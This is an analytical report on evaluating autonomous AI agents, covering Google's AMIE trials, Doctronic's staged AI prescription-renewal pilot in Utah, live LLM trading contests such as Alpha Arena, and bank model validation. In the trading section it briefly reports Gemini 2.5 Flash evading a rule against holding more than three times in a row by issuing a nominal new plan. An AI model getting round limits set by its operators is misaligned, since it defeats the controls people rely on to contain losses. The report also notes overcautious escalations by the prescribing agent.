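The results justify a larger trial with a comparison arm and continued supervision. AMIE never worked alone in the study, so the results don't justify letting it do so now. The researchers also hold this view, writing that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management", as quoted by Hits Radio. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs in Britain, told the station that larger, independent studies should also test whether patients do better.

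Live supervision takes too much clinician time for routine use, since one physician watches the whole chat and a second clinician still sees the patient. Brodeur and colleagues describe less demanding arrangements. At Alan, a health company, a physician must rate each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes. In a simulated study, Google had AMIE take the history but give its diagnosis and plan only to an overseeing physician. A practice could compare one of these arrangements with live supervision before relaxing its checks, much as Utah is granting autonomy to a prescription agent in stages. It would also make sense to use actors to test how AMIE responds to emergencies before including patients who might have one.

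Google Research's *SymptomAI* describes a later, much larger study in which Google randomly assigned 13,917 real participants to one of five experimental agents that ask about symptoms and suggest diagnoses. This design can show which agent does better, but not whether any of them improves on ordinary care.

The more direct successor to the Boston study is a randomised trial with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. Schaekermann and Chen announced it in February 2026, subject to ethics approval, and Google later confirmed that it had begun. The trial will recruit patients across the United States and compare AI with standard practice in online care. Google has not yet published results.

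## A prescription agent in Utah: autonomy granted in stages

AMIE and the Kenyan system only give advice, but Doctronic's agent renews prescriptions. At first a doctor must approve every renewal, which puts the agent at A2 on Liu and Liu's scale. If the early results are good, Utah will let it send renewals straight to the pharmacy, which would raise it to A3. This approach, known as staged release, gives an agent more autonomy as evidence accumulates.

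State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah has a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which officials can waive state rules for a limited time while a company tests an AI product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) gives Doctronic such a waiver for 12 months. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025, and Doctronic's service opened in January 2026.

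### From pill bottle to pharmacy

The agreement sets out the process in detail:

1. The patient creates an account, learns that the service uses AI and proves their identity. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) adds that patients confirm they are in Utah, choose a drug and a pharmacy, upload an ID and a selfie, and pay $4.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches the patient's.
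3. The agent searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
4. The agent asks what the drug is for, how well it works and whether it has side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that are due.
5. The agent compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It then either approves a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case, which means passing it to a physician.
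6. The pharmacy receives the renewal with a label saying that it came from an AI system. A pharmacist who has doubts can send it to a Doctronic physician.

Patients can ask for a human review at any point. The agent can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioid painkillers, and the company also excluded all injected drugs. The agent can renew about 190 drugs, including vitamin D, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

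### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Measures added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests approved, agreement with physicians, successful transmission |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the renewal has gone out | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review | Patient satisfaction, time taken |

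The agreement names these measures but sets no minimum score for the agent. Utah's later agreement with another company, Legion Health, does set one. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's agent on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's published results would not meet that standard.

A pass mark fixed in advance makes it harder to explain away a poor result, but 99% may be the wrong mark. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, reports that physicians agree with Doctronic's agent about as often as they agree with each other. If two careful doctors disagree on several renewals in every hundred, an agent may score 99% because its cases were easy or its reviewers deferred to it.

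Accounts of the phases also differ. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* gives the first review as 250 prescriptions for each class of drug, whereas the agreement sets it at 250 patients in all, or little more than one per drug on average. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of only 10% of cases, which would mean physicians review about 100 of the 1,000 patients' cases instead of all of them. This may reflect a change to the plan, which the state can amend in writing.

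### The first five months

In May, Utah published data from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for instance because the patient needed new laboratory tests. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information first. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

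Some accounts give the agent's concordance rate, the share of cases in which a human reviewer agrees with its decision, as 97% instead of 91%. According to Fierce Healthcare, the 91% counts only the first physician's view. When that physician asked for more information, a second one reviewed the case, and the 97% counts every renewal that either of them found appropriate.

Second physicians saw only the disputed cases, so this way of counting can raise the rate but not lower it. If they had also checked the undisputed renewals and questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have approved about 86% of the agent's renewals (0.91 × 0.95).

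Neither figure includes the escalations. Counting both kinds of decision, the first physician agreed with the agent in about 85% of cases:

0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69 ≈ 0.85

At the launch, Doctronic said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). The figure comes from a study of 500 online urgent-care visits. Two of its authors, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, run Doctronic. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. So in at least 91 cases, the plans counted as matching although the leading diagnoses differed. That can be reasonable, since many minor illnesses need the same treatment, but it suggests that a match was easy to achieve. The visits concerned new complaints rather than long-term drugs, so the drop from 99% to 91% is not evidence that the agent got worse.

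About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its web page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement between the agent and a physician as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the state thought its safeguards would protect typical users. The state had no robust evidence of benefit yet because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

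In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Seven months into the partnership, by Fierce Healthcare's count, the pilot was still in phase one. In October, Bruce (2026) listed the Doctronic pilot in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* alongside pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI.

The agreement was due to end on 24 October 2026 unless the state granted the single extension allowed, which could last up to 12 months. As of early December, neither the state nor Doctronic appears to have announced an extension or a move to phase two. The state has started an independent review of the data, but no result seems to be public.

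### Why agreement is not correctness

A physician's agreement is good evidence that a renewal was right only if the physician would have noticed a wrong one. There are several reasons to doubt that the physicians in Utah would have.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company benefits from a high approval rate. They questioned 9% of the agent's renewals but 31% of its escalations, so their disagreement, relative to the number of decisions, mostly favored more renewals. The agent may well be too cautious, but only outside reviewers could show that convincingly.

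The physicians also reviewed a decision the agent had already made. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, fears that reviewers will come to approve the agent's decisions without properly checking them. Kenyan clinicians seldom followed AI Consult's red alerts in full, so deference is not inevitable. But those clinicians had met the patient and had their own plan, whereas a physician in Utah starts with the agent's recommendation and the information it collected.

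The physician's review also depends on the information the agent collects. If the agent fails to ask a patient on a blood thinner about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the physician may approve the renewal without knowing that anything is wrong. The physicians in Nigeria who judged care plans only on paper had the same problem.

Finally, most requests are for drugs that a doctor would renew anyway. Suppose that whenever a physician called an escalation overly cautious, they would have renewed the drug. Physicians would then have approved about 74% of all requests:

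0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.31 ≈ 0.74

An agent that approved every renewal without asking any questions would therefore have agreed with them 74% of the time. Doctronic's 85% is only 11 percentage points higher. Corrected for chance agreement, it is about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The agent that approved everything would also be far more dangerous, because all its errors would be renewals that a doctor would have stopped.

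For a stronger test, physicians from outside the company could decide each case from the full medical record before seeing the agent's answer. The state could also mix in invented requests with a hidden danger, such as a new diagnosis of kidney disease. These would show how often the agent misses a problem and how often the reviewers miss it too.

### What an absence of harm can establish

Even perfect reviewers would need many cases to detect rare harms. Suppose each case has a probability p of causing serious harm, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

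(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By statisticians' rule of three, if there is no serious harm in 250 cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of harm is 3/250, or 1.2%. After 1,250 cases without serious harm, it is 0.24%. The true rate may be far lower, but even if no serious harm occurred in either phase, the results could not rule out a rate of 0.24%. At that rate, a service that handled 100,000 renewals a year would seriously harm about 240 patients.

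Even these limits are too optimistic for Utah. In phase one a physician can stop a dangerous renewal, so if no patient is harmed, that shows only that the agent and physician are safe together. The state could learn more from this phase by counting the dangerous renewals that physicians stopped. The agent works without that protection for only the 1,000 patients in phase two, so the limit for the agent alone is 0.3%. The rule also assumes that someone notices every harm. If the company and the public report only half of the harms, the limit doubles to 6/n.

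An overall limit also gives little information about a particular drug. If five of the first 250 patients take a certain blood thinner and none is harmed, the rate of serious harm for that drug could still be as high as 45%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/n is a poor approximation with so few cases.) A rate that high is implausible for an ordinary renewal, but we know that from pharmacists' and doctors' experience with the drug, not from the pilot.

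The calculation also applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it too cautious. That might help patients who need their drugs quickly, but it would also change the agent. As Pan and colleagues argue, evidence about reliability applies only to an exact configuration, so a less cautious version should go through at least part of the review again. The state seems less eager than the company to make this change, and wrote in its data sheet that "for a new system like this, overcaution is appropriate and welcome".

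In phase three, reviewers would see few of the agent's errors. If they check a random 10% of renewals, about 29 dangerous ones would have to go out before there was a 95% chance that the sample included at least one. With a 5% sample, the number is about 59. The quarterly analysis of escalated cases won't find the missed errors, because it covers only cases the agent has already flagged as doubtful. The agreement also provides for a model judge, an AI model that grades another system's work, to check every conversation. It might catch more errors, but if it reads only the conversation, it won't have any information the agent failed to obtain. Reviewing a larger share of renewals for the riskier drugs would be a better use of physicians' time.

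### The example of driverless cars

There is far more evidence on Waymo's driverless taxis than on any medical agent. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, 2026).

The Utah pilot needs such a comparison but doesn't have one. Doctors also renew drugs that they should have stopped, so an agent could cause some harm and still be safer than usual practice. An agent with no recorded harm over 1,250 patients could also be more dangerous than usual practice. Without the rate of harm in ordinary renewals, the state can't tell whether the agent is safer or more dangerous.

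Yet even Waymo's average did not predict the incidents of November 2026. Several of its cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Waymo says nobody was hurt, so the incidents would not have raised its injury rate.

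The 82% may still be right, but an average over all miles mostly reflects ordinary driving, and a count of injuries leaves out dangerous behaviour that happens not to injure anyone. For Doctronic, the equivalent of a rare driving hazard might be an interaction between two drugs that few patients take together. An evaluator would need to test such cases deliberately, because a sample of 1,250 patients could easily include none.

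### The medical board and the state

In a letter dated 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor may need to adjust the dose, check for side effects and interactions, or notice that the drug no longer works. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment could stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for years.

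The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that several medical professionals reviewed the pilot before launch and that the agent covers the same points as a doctor would. It adds that a physician still approves every renewal and that the state can cancel the pilot at any time. That is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases, when nobody will make the clinical decision to renew before the patient receives the drug.

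The state also invited the board to examine the concordance data. In a June letter to the board, the American College of Physicians argued that concordance alone can't establish that the agent is safe to work independently, and that the renewals physicians questioned are a reason to keep physicians involved. It opposes autonomous renewals until there is independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the agent misses important problems or wrongly approves or denies renewals.

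That standard is demanding, but phase one offers a chance to collect much of the evidence without exposing patients to an unsupervised agent. Follow-up is harder, because it has to track whether patients take their drugs more regularly and whether their blood pressure or diabetes is better controlled. These outcomes matter more than satisfaction and speed, the measures the agreement adds in phase three.

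The state has since begun working with some of the pilot's critics. It has set up a working group with the board and asked it to help assess about 40 proposals for new pilots. It has also formed an advisory group that includes clinicians and Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who had criticised the pilot. Mello (2026) discusses the pilot's safeguards in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. TechTarget reports her concern that the maker of such a system could change it significantly once it is in use, with less scrutiny than it received at the start.

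### Should the agent see the patient's medical record?

Critics also objected that the agent can renew a drug without seeing the patient's medical record. In a policy memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) accepts that this is a disadvantage. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but a full record may include laboratory results, blood pressure readings and new diagnoses. For example, a patient taking an antidepressant might not mention a recent diagnosis of bipolar disorder, even though the diagnosis could make the drug unsuitable.

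The state's main defence is that ordinary renewals are often based on little information too. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent results. Online clinics renew drugs for people whose records they can't see. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. But an emergency refill is a stopgap, while Doctronic can supply a drug for up to 90 days at a time. The memorandum concedes that the comparison is only a partial defence, because missing information matters most in the long-term conditions that Doctronic treats.

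Officials could require access to the patient's record or, failing that, a free video appointment with a clinician; recommend both and document why patients declined; or leave the pilot unchanged. They chose to recommend both, partly because 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and so may have no record to retrieve. But those patients could have met the requirement by accepting the free appointment, which weakens this argument.

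The officials also argue that the strict rule would add little safety because the list of drugs already excludes those that need regular laboratory tests. Yet later in the same memorandum they propose requiring laboratory results for some drugs on the list. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel would need current results on file, questions about bleeding before every renewal, and a physician visit after about 90 days. Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The officials also propose removing flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. The state later told the board that it had removed one drug, presumably flecainide.

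These changes followed public comments by members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards. The changes show that experts can find problems before any patient is harmed. If the agent had handled flecainide badly, a concordance rate averaged over 190 drugs would hardly have changed.

The compromise also lets the state test how much the record matters. For patients who agree to share it, Doctronic could run the agent twice, with and without the record, and count how often the decision changes. If it almost never changed for blood pressure drugs but often changed for blood thinners, the state could require the record only for drugs where it makes a difference. Patients who share their records may differ from those who decline, so the result might not apply to everyone, but it would be better evidence than a comparison with emergency refills.

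## Trading agents with live money: telling skill from luck

A trading agent's profit or loss shows up in its account immediately, whereas the harm from a wrongly renewed prescription may take months to appear. The account balance also measures the end outcome directly, since the purpose of the work is to make money. But over a few weeks luck can move the balance far more than skill does, and the usual remedy, testing on years of past prices, works badly for language models.

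### Why backtests mislead

A backtest is a simulated run of a trading strategy on past prices. For the test to be fair, the strategy must use only what a trader could have known on the simulated date. Traders call a breach of this rule look-ahead bias. An ordinary program has only the data its developer gives it, so the developer can withhold everything later than that date. But a language model's training text may already contain the later prices, or news about them. ThinkAdvisor (2026) gives the example of a model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020, a month its training data already cover. Even if the model recalls no prices, a training article explaining why Nvidia's shares soared in 2023 may be enough to make it favour Nvidia in a test set at the start of that year.

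*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. The researchers had them trade NASDAQ-100 stocks in the middle two quarters of 2021 and again in the second half of 2024. The market rose almost equally in both periods (13.8% and 13.4%), but the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second.

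Two half-years are a small sample, so some of that fall could be chance, but the researchers' other tests make memory a likely cause. They asked three leading models 2,000 questions about markets in 2022 and early 2023, such as what Nvidia's closing price was on a given day. The models scored 85% on prices and 90% on trends. When the researchers altered the agents' inputs, for instance by replacing price histories with random ones, 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same.

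The choice of stocks and dates can also make an agent look better in a backtest than it is. Several published tests covered less than a year and fewer than ten stocks, often famous winners such as Tesla. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces FINSABER, a framework for testing whether the reported gains hold over two decades and more than 100 stocks. It charges a commission on each trade and includes companies that later left the stock exchange. Omitting those companies would create survivorship bias by removing failures from the record.

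The team first repeated a six-month test from 2022–23 in which an agent called FinMem had reportedly gained 62% on Tesla. In the repeat, FinMem gained 5% with GPT-4o and 20% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The table gives average annual returns in the long tests for FinMem, a second agent called FinAgent, and an investor who buys and holds the stocks.

| Stocks | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
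| Tesla | 37.8% | 42.2% | 59.8% |
| Netflix | 23.9% | 12.6% | 16.8% |
| 91 stocks chosen at random | 6.7% | −0.1% | 4.5% |
| 84 stocks chosen for strong past returns | 9.9% | 3.6% | 14.0% |

Tesla is the kind of stock a researcher would pick with hindsight. FinAgent also earned more than buy-and-hold on the 84 strong stocks, but less per unit of risk. Li, Kim and colleagues kept later data out of the agents' inputs but could not remove it from the models' training. Models like GPT-4o had trained on data from most of those two decades. This should have helped the agents, so their failure to beat buy-and-hold on the random stocks is stronger evidence against them.

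*AlphaForgeBench* (2026) tries to get around the problem by having models write whole trading strategies as code. It runs the code on past prices across several assets and market conditions, and checks whether repeated attempts give similar results. Because the model writes the code in advance, it can't react to a price it half remembers, but it might still choose a rule because its training text describes that rule as profitable. The surest protection is to test live, on prices that did not exist when the developer trained the model.

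### Six models with $10,000 each

The best-known live test is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. Its report, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, describes the first season, which began in October 2025. Six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade six cryptocurrencies for 17 days. Every two or three minutes, software sent each model the latest prices, some technical indicators and the state of its account, then carried out its decision without human approval. The models all had the same prompt and no access to news.

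The models traded perpetual futures, which let a trader bet on a coin's price rising (a long position) or falling (a short position) without owning the coin. Traders can use leverage to take positions larger than the money behind them, here up to 20 times larger. On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bet on Bitcoin rising, with 20 times leverage. Bitcoin rose 2.8% in under 16 hours, and the trade made about $1,840, or 18% of the account. Just before that trade closed, Claude's three open positions were together worth 7.4 times its account, so a 1% fall in those coins would have cost it 7.4% of the account.

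The final returns below come from Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of the contest. The descriptions of trading habits come from Sina, Nof1's early observations and the software company iWeaver.

| Model | Final return | Trading habits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | 43 trades, with the largest positions |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | 92% long, holding for about 35 hours on average |
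| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | Hardly ever short |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | Often short |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | 238 trades, often short |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | Often short, with the lowest stated confidence |

The average loss was 28%. According to iWeaver, Gemini paid about $1,331 in fees, which was over 13% of its starting money and nearly a quarter of its loss. The contest had no baseline for comparison, such as an account that bought Bitcoin and held it.

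The two leaders' returns had been far higher a week before the contest ended. *Zero alpha*, a blog post on the contest (Ross, 2025), reports that Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money by about 27 October, before the market turned. If the contest had stopped that day, both would have looked like brilliant traders.

### How long a track record has to be

Investors judge a return against the risk behind it. The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate (what a safe investment such as a short-term government bond pays) divided by the volatility of returns:

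S = (average return − risk-free rate) / standard deviation of returns

The ratio also determines how long it takes to tell skill from luck. Suppose an agent's daily returns average m above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of s. Over n days, the uncertainty in that average is s/√n. The t-statistic, which compares the average with its uncertainty, is therefore

t = m / (s/√n) = (m/s) × √n

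Over a year of N trading days, the average return grows N times but the volatility only √N times, so the annual Sharpe ratio is (m/s) × √N. Substituting this gives

t ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √(years observed)

By convention, t has to reach about 2 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. An agent with a true annual ratio of 1 would need about four years for its expected t to reach 2. After 17 days, or 0.047 years, its expected t is 0.2.

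After four years, an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has a t-statistic of 2 on average, so it has only an even chance of reaching that threshold. Raising the chance to 80% takes about eight years. In FINSABER, buying and holding the 91 randomly selected stocks gave an average Sharpe ratio of 0.315, and at that ratio it would take about 40 years to reach t = 2. AI companies replace their models long before four years have passed, so returns alone are unlikely to show conclusively whether a particular model has skill.

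A Sharpe ratio also means little without its time unit. iWeaver reports DeepSeek's as about 0.359, the best in the contest, but doesn't state whether it is daily or annual. An annual ratio of 0.359 would give t = 0.08 after 17 days. A daily ratio would give t = 1.5, which is still below 2.

### The luckiest of six

A contest makes matters worse because people look at the winner, and the winner is partly whoever had the most luck. Suppose six agents have no skill at all, trade independently and break even on average, with a daily volatility of 5%. Over 17 days their returns have a standard deviation of

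5% × √17 ≈ 20.6%

The largest of six independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. The best of the six should therefore gain about

1.27 × 20.6% ≈ 26%

Qwen won Alpha Arena with 22.3%.

The contest's own results suggest that 5% is too low. The six final returns have a standard deviation of 34.5 percentage points, which corresponds to about 8.4% a day. That is plausible for accounts with positions several times their own size, like Claude's. With this spread, luck alone would put the winner about 44 points above the average, and Qwen finished 50 points above it. Luck could therefore explain the ranking. But the comparison is partly circular, because real differences in skill would also widen the spread, so it can't rule skill out.

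Ross approached the question differently, by simulating a trader that makes random bets on the same coins with similar leverage and frequency. About 10% of these simulated traders did as well as the leading model had done in late October. That may sound almost significant, but Alpha Arena had six entrants. If each had a 10% chance of such a result, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would achieve it is

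1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

The coins tend to move together, so the models were not really independent and the true figure is probably somewhat lower. Ross found that by the end of the contest, none of the models had done better than random trading.

### The second round

Nof1 ran another round, season 1.5, in November and December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology stocks, in four parallel contests with $10,000 per model in each. According to ForkLog, the baseline contest gave models news and a memory of past decisions, "Monk Mode" emphasised preserving capital, "Situational Awareness" showed models how their rivals were doing, and "Max Leverage" required high leverage on every trade.

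According to ThinkAdvisor, the models together lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. Sina reports that the best model, Grok 4.20, gained 34.59% in the Situational Awareness contest but 12.11% across all four contests. The second figure is fairer because the first is the best of 32 results. Aigazine gives the winner's final balance as $14,673, a gain of about 47%, so public accounts of the winning return differ.

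The largest of 32 draws lies about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. If these results were as widely spread as those of season 1, the best one would be about 71 points above the average by luck alone. Grok's 34.59% was about 68 points above it. Stocks usually move less than cryptocurrencies, so the actual spread may have been narrower, which would make Grok's result more impressive.

ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 contests and other trials of AI in markets, and that in each one at least one model made money. The same selection effect explains this. If each of six entrants had an independent one-in-three chance of a profit, at least one would make money in 91% of contests. The median model made money in only two of the 11, which is much better evidence of how an agent chosen in advance would do.

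### Does general ability predict trading results?

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. The prices and news were live but the money was simulated, and the paper's equations include no trading fees. Each model divided one portfolio among 15 large US stocks and cash, and another among bets on Polymarket, a site where people trade on the outcome of events such as a rise in interest rates.

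All 21 models made money on stocks, from 1.8% to 6.3%, which suggests a rising market more than 21 skilled traders. On Polymarket only four did, and returns ranged from −58% to +21%. GPT-4.1 had the best stock return and lost 34% on Polymarket. Its annual Sharpe ratio on stocks was 2.64, which sounds excellent, but 50 trading days are about a fifth of a year:

t ≈ 2.64 × √(50/252) ≈ 1.2

So even the best of 21 models fell well short of 2.

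Yu and colleagues also compared trading results with each model's score on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes for the better of two chatbot answers. The rank correlation was 0.054 for stocks and −0.38 for Polymarket. They conclude that strong general ability does not lead to strong trading performance. LMArena rank didn't predict the results here, but 21 models are too few to rule out a relationship. The 95% interval for the stock correlation runs from roughly −0.4 to +0.5, and fifty days of returns are noisy enough to hide a real link.

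Yu and colleagues also recalculated each model's returns as if it had acted several days late. If a model times its trades well, a delay should lower its returns. On Polymarket, delay lowered returns by about 2%, but on stocks a two-day delay raised them very slightly. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents do not trade at random, but the stock result hardly supports that.

### What a short test can reveal

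Seventeen days is too short a period to judge trading models by their profit, but it gives an evaluator enough decisions to study their behaviour. Each model in Alpha Arena was called every two or three minutes and made between 8,000 and 12,000 decisions. An evaluator can check each decision for the size of the bet, its cost and whether it followed the rules.

Financial expertise helps most with position sizing. Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) describes a game in which four models saw newspaper front pages a day early, with any mention of market moves removed, and bet on US stocks and bonds. The front pages came from 2008 to 2022, so memory may have helped the models guess which way prices moved. Claude was right 61% of the time and ChatGPT 54%. Elm had told the models to play as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor with their entire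 savings at stake, but the average stock bet was 7 to 12 times the player's wealth.

Bets that large can lose money even when the odds are favourable. The growth rate of an account is roughly

growth ≈ average return − (standard deviation)² / 2

The more powerful version of Gemini had an average return of 8.3% a day with a standard deviation of 53.3%. Its compound growth rate was therefore about 0.083 − 0.533²/2, or −6% a day, and it lost nearly half its money on average. Elm's rule of thumb sets volatility at the expected Sharpe ratio divided by the investor's risk aversion, which it puts at 2 to 4 for such an investor. With a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.3, that gives a volatility of 7.5% to 15% a day, whereas the standard versions of the models ran at about 19% to 39%. All four models could explain this kind of calculation for coin-toss bets, but they did not apply it to markets. When Elm told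 the models to use its book on the subject, Gemini's daily volatility fell to 9.9% and it finished with a profit.

Overtrading is just as easy to observe. In Nof1's early runs, the models took many tiny profits that fees wiped out. Nof1 then rewrote the prompt to ask for fewer, larger positions and introduced leverage, so its changes were partly responsible for the large bets in season 1. Overtrading persisted in Situational Awareness, where Qwen made 1,418 trades and Grok 4.20 made 158. If Qwen had paid about $5.60 per trade, as Gemini did in season 1, its fees would have totaled almost $8,000 on a $10,000 account, though fees vary with the exchange and position size.

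Qwen made only 43 trades in season 1. Nof1 reports that the models' habits were consistent across its early runs, but those runs shared a market and much of their setup. A firm that chose Qwen because it traded cryptocurrencies sparingly would not have seen the same restraint with stocks.

Small changes in wording also affected the models, as they did in the Princeton tests. Several models misread price lists that ran from newest to oldest, even when a note explained the order. Others became inconsistent when the prompt used both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing.

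Nof1 also saw a model evade a limit. In one trial version, Gemini 2.5 Flash could choose "hold" no more than three times in a row. Its reasoning included a complaint about the rule, and it then issued a new trading plan, which counted as a different action, and went back to holding. This lost no money, so a profit figure would not have shown it. A broker would still want to know, because the next limit a model evades might be one on the size of a loss.

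### The case for live contests

Nof1 argues that fixed tests soon end up in training data, so high scores partly reflect memorization. A live market keeps changing, and trading real money exposes an agent to fees and to other traders trying to profit from its mistakes. Outsiders can verify the trades in the exchange's public records. The company admits that the season was too short, that its prompt may have biased the results and that early successes might be luck.

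The argument about memory is sound, but it only justifies using live prices, which LiveTradeBench did without real money. For small accounts in busy markets, a simulation that charged realistic fees would probably produce results close to those of real trading. Real money does attract attention, which Nof1 says is one of its aims. Nof1 also has a commercial interest, since it plans to sell a system that ordinary investors can use to build trading agents. Its founder, Jay Azhang, nevertheless told ThinkAdvisor that simply giving a language model money to trade is "not a thing yet".

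Better controls would do more than larger stakes to help tell skill from luck. According to Sina, Nof1 plans longer runs and comparisons with buy-and-hold and other simple strategies, but its second season had not begun by late November 2026. Random traders like Ross's would be easy to add. Nof1 could also run 20 copies of each model at once to separate the model's habits from the randomness in its output. All 20 would still trade in the same market, though, so they could not replace years of data.

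Public contests may also miss the best agents. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues that anyone whose agent starts to beat the market will keep it secret, because trading with it pays better than publicity. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told ThinkAdvisor that the same agents should do better inside a top hedge fund, with access to its research and faster trading.

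## Agents in banks: model validation, supervised live tests and a reversed rollout

Nof1 risked its own money in Alpha Arena, but a bank that uses an agent may be risking its customers' money, and it answers to supervisors who can ask how it tested the agent. Banks already have a method for testing the statistical models they use to decide who gets a loan or to estimate possible losses, but that method is poorly suited to agents.

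### How banks tested models before agents

In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. The guidance sets out how banks should manage the risks of their models, and defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into numerical estimates. A model can do damage because it contains errors, or because a bank uses a sound model for the wrong purpose, such as applying a loan model built on salaried borrowers to the self-employed.

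To validate a model under SR 11-7, reviewers first assess its conceptual soundness, meaning whether its theory, data and assumptions are reasonable. They also change the inputs slightly to see whether the output moves about as much as it should. Once the model is in use, the bank monitors it, compares it with other models and studies overrides, the cases in which staff ignore or reverse its output. If overrides are frequent, or usually improve the result, the model probably needs rebuilding.

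The third part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's forecasts with what happened. For example, a bank might use a model to forecast each day a trading loss that should be exceeded on only 1% of days. If the model is correct, losses will exceed the forecast on about 2.5 days in a year of 250 trading days. A correct model would still have five or more such days in about 11% of years, so five is a reason to look closer. It would have ten or more in less than one year in 1,000, so ten is strong evidence that the model is wrong.

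SR 11-7 also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. These reviewers need the right incentives, technical competence and enough influence to force a change. In general, they should not have built the model or have a stake in its approval. Doctronic's own physicians in Utah were competent to review its renewals, but they would have had trouble meeting the requirement on incentives.

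The regulators were wary of relying on a model's users for this work because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

### The 2026 revision leaves agents out

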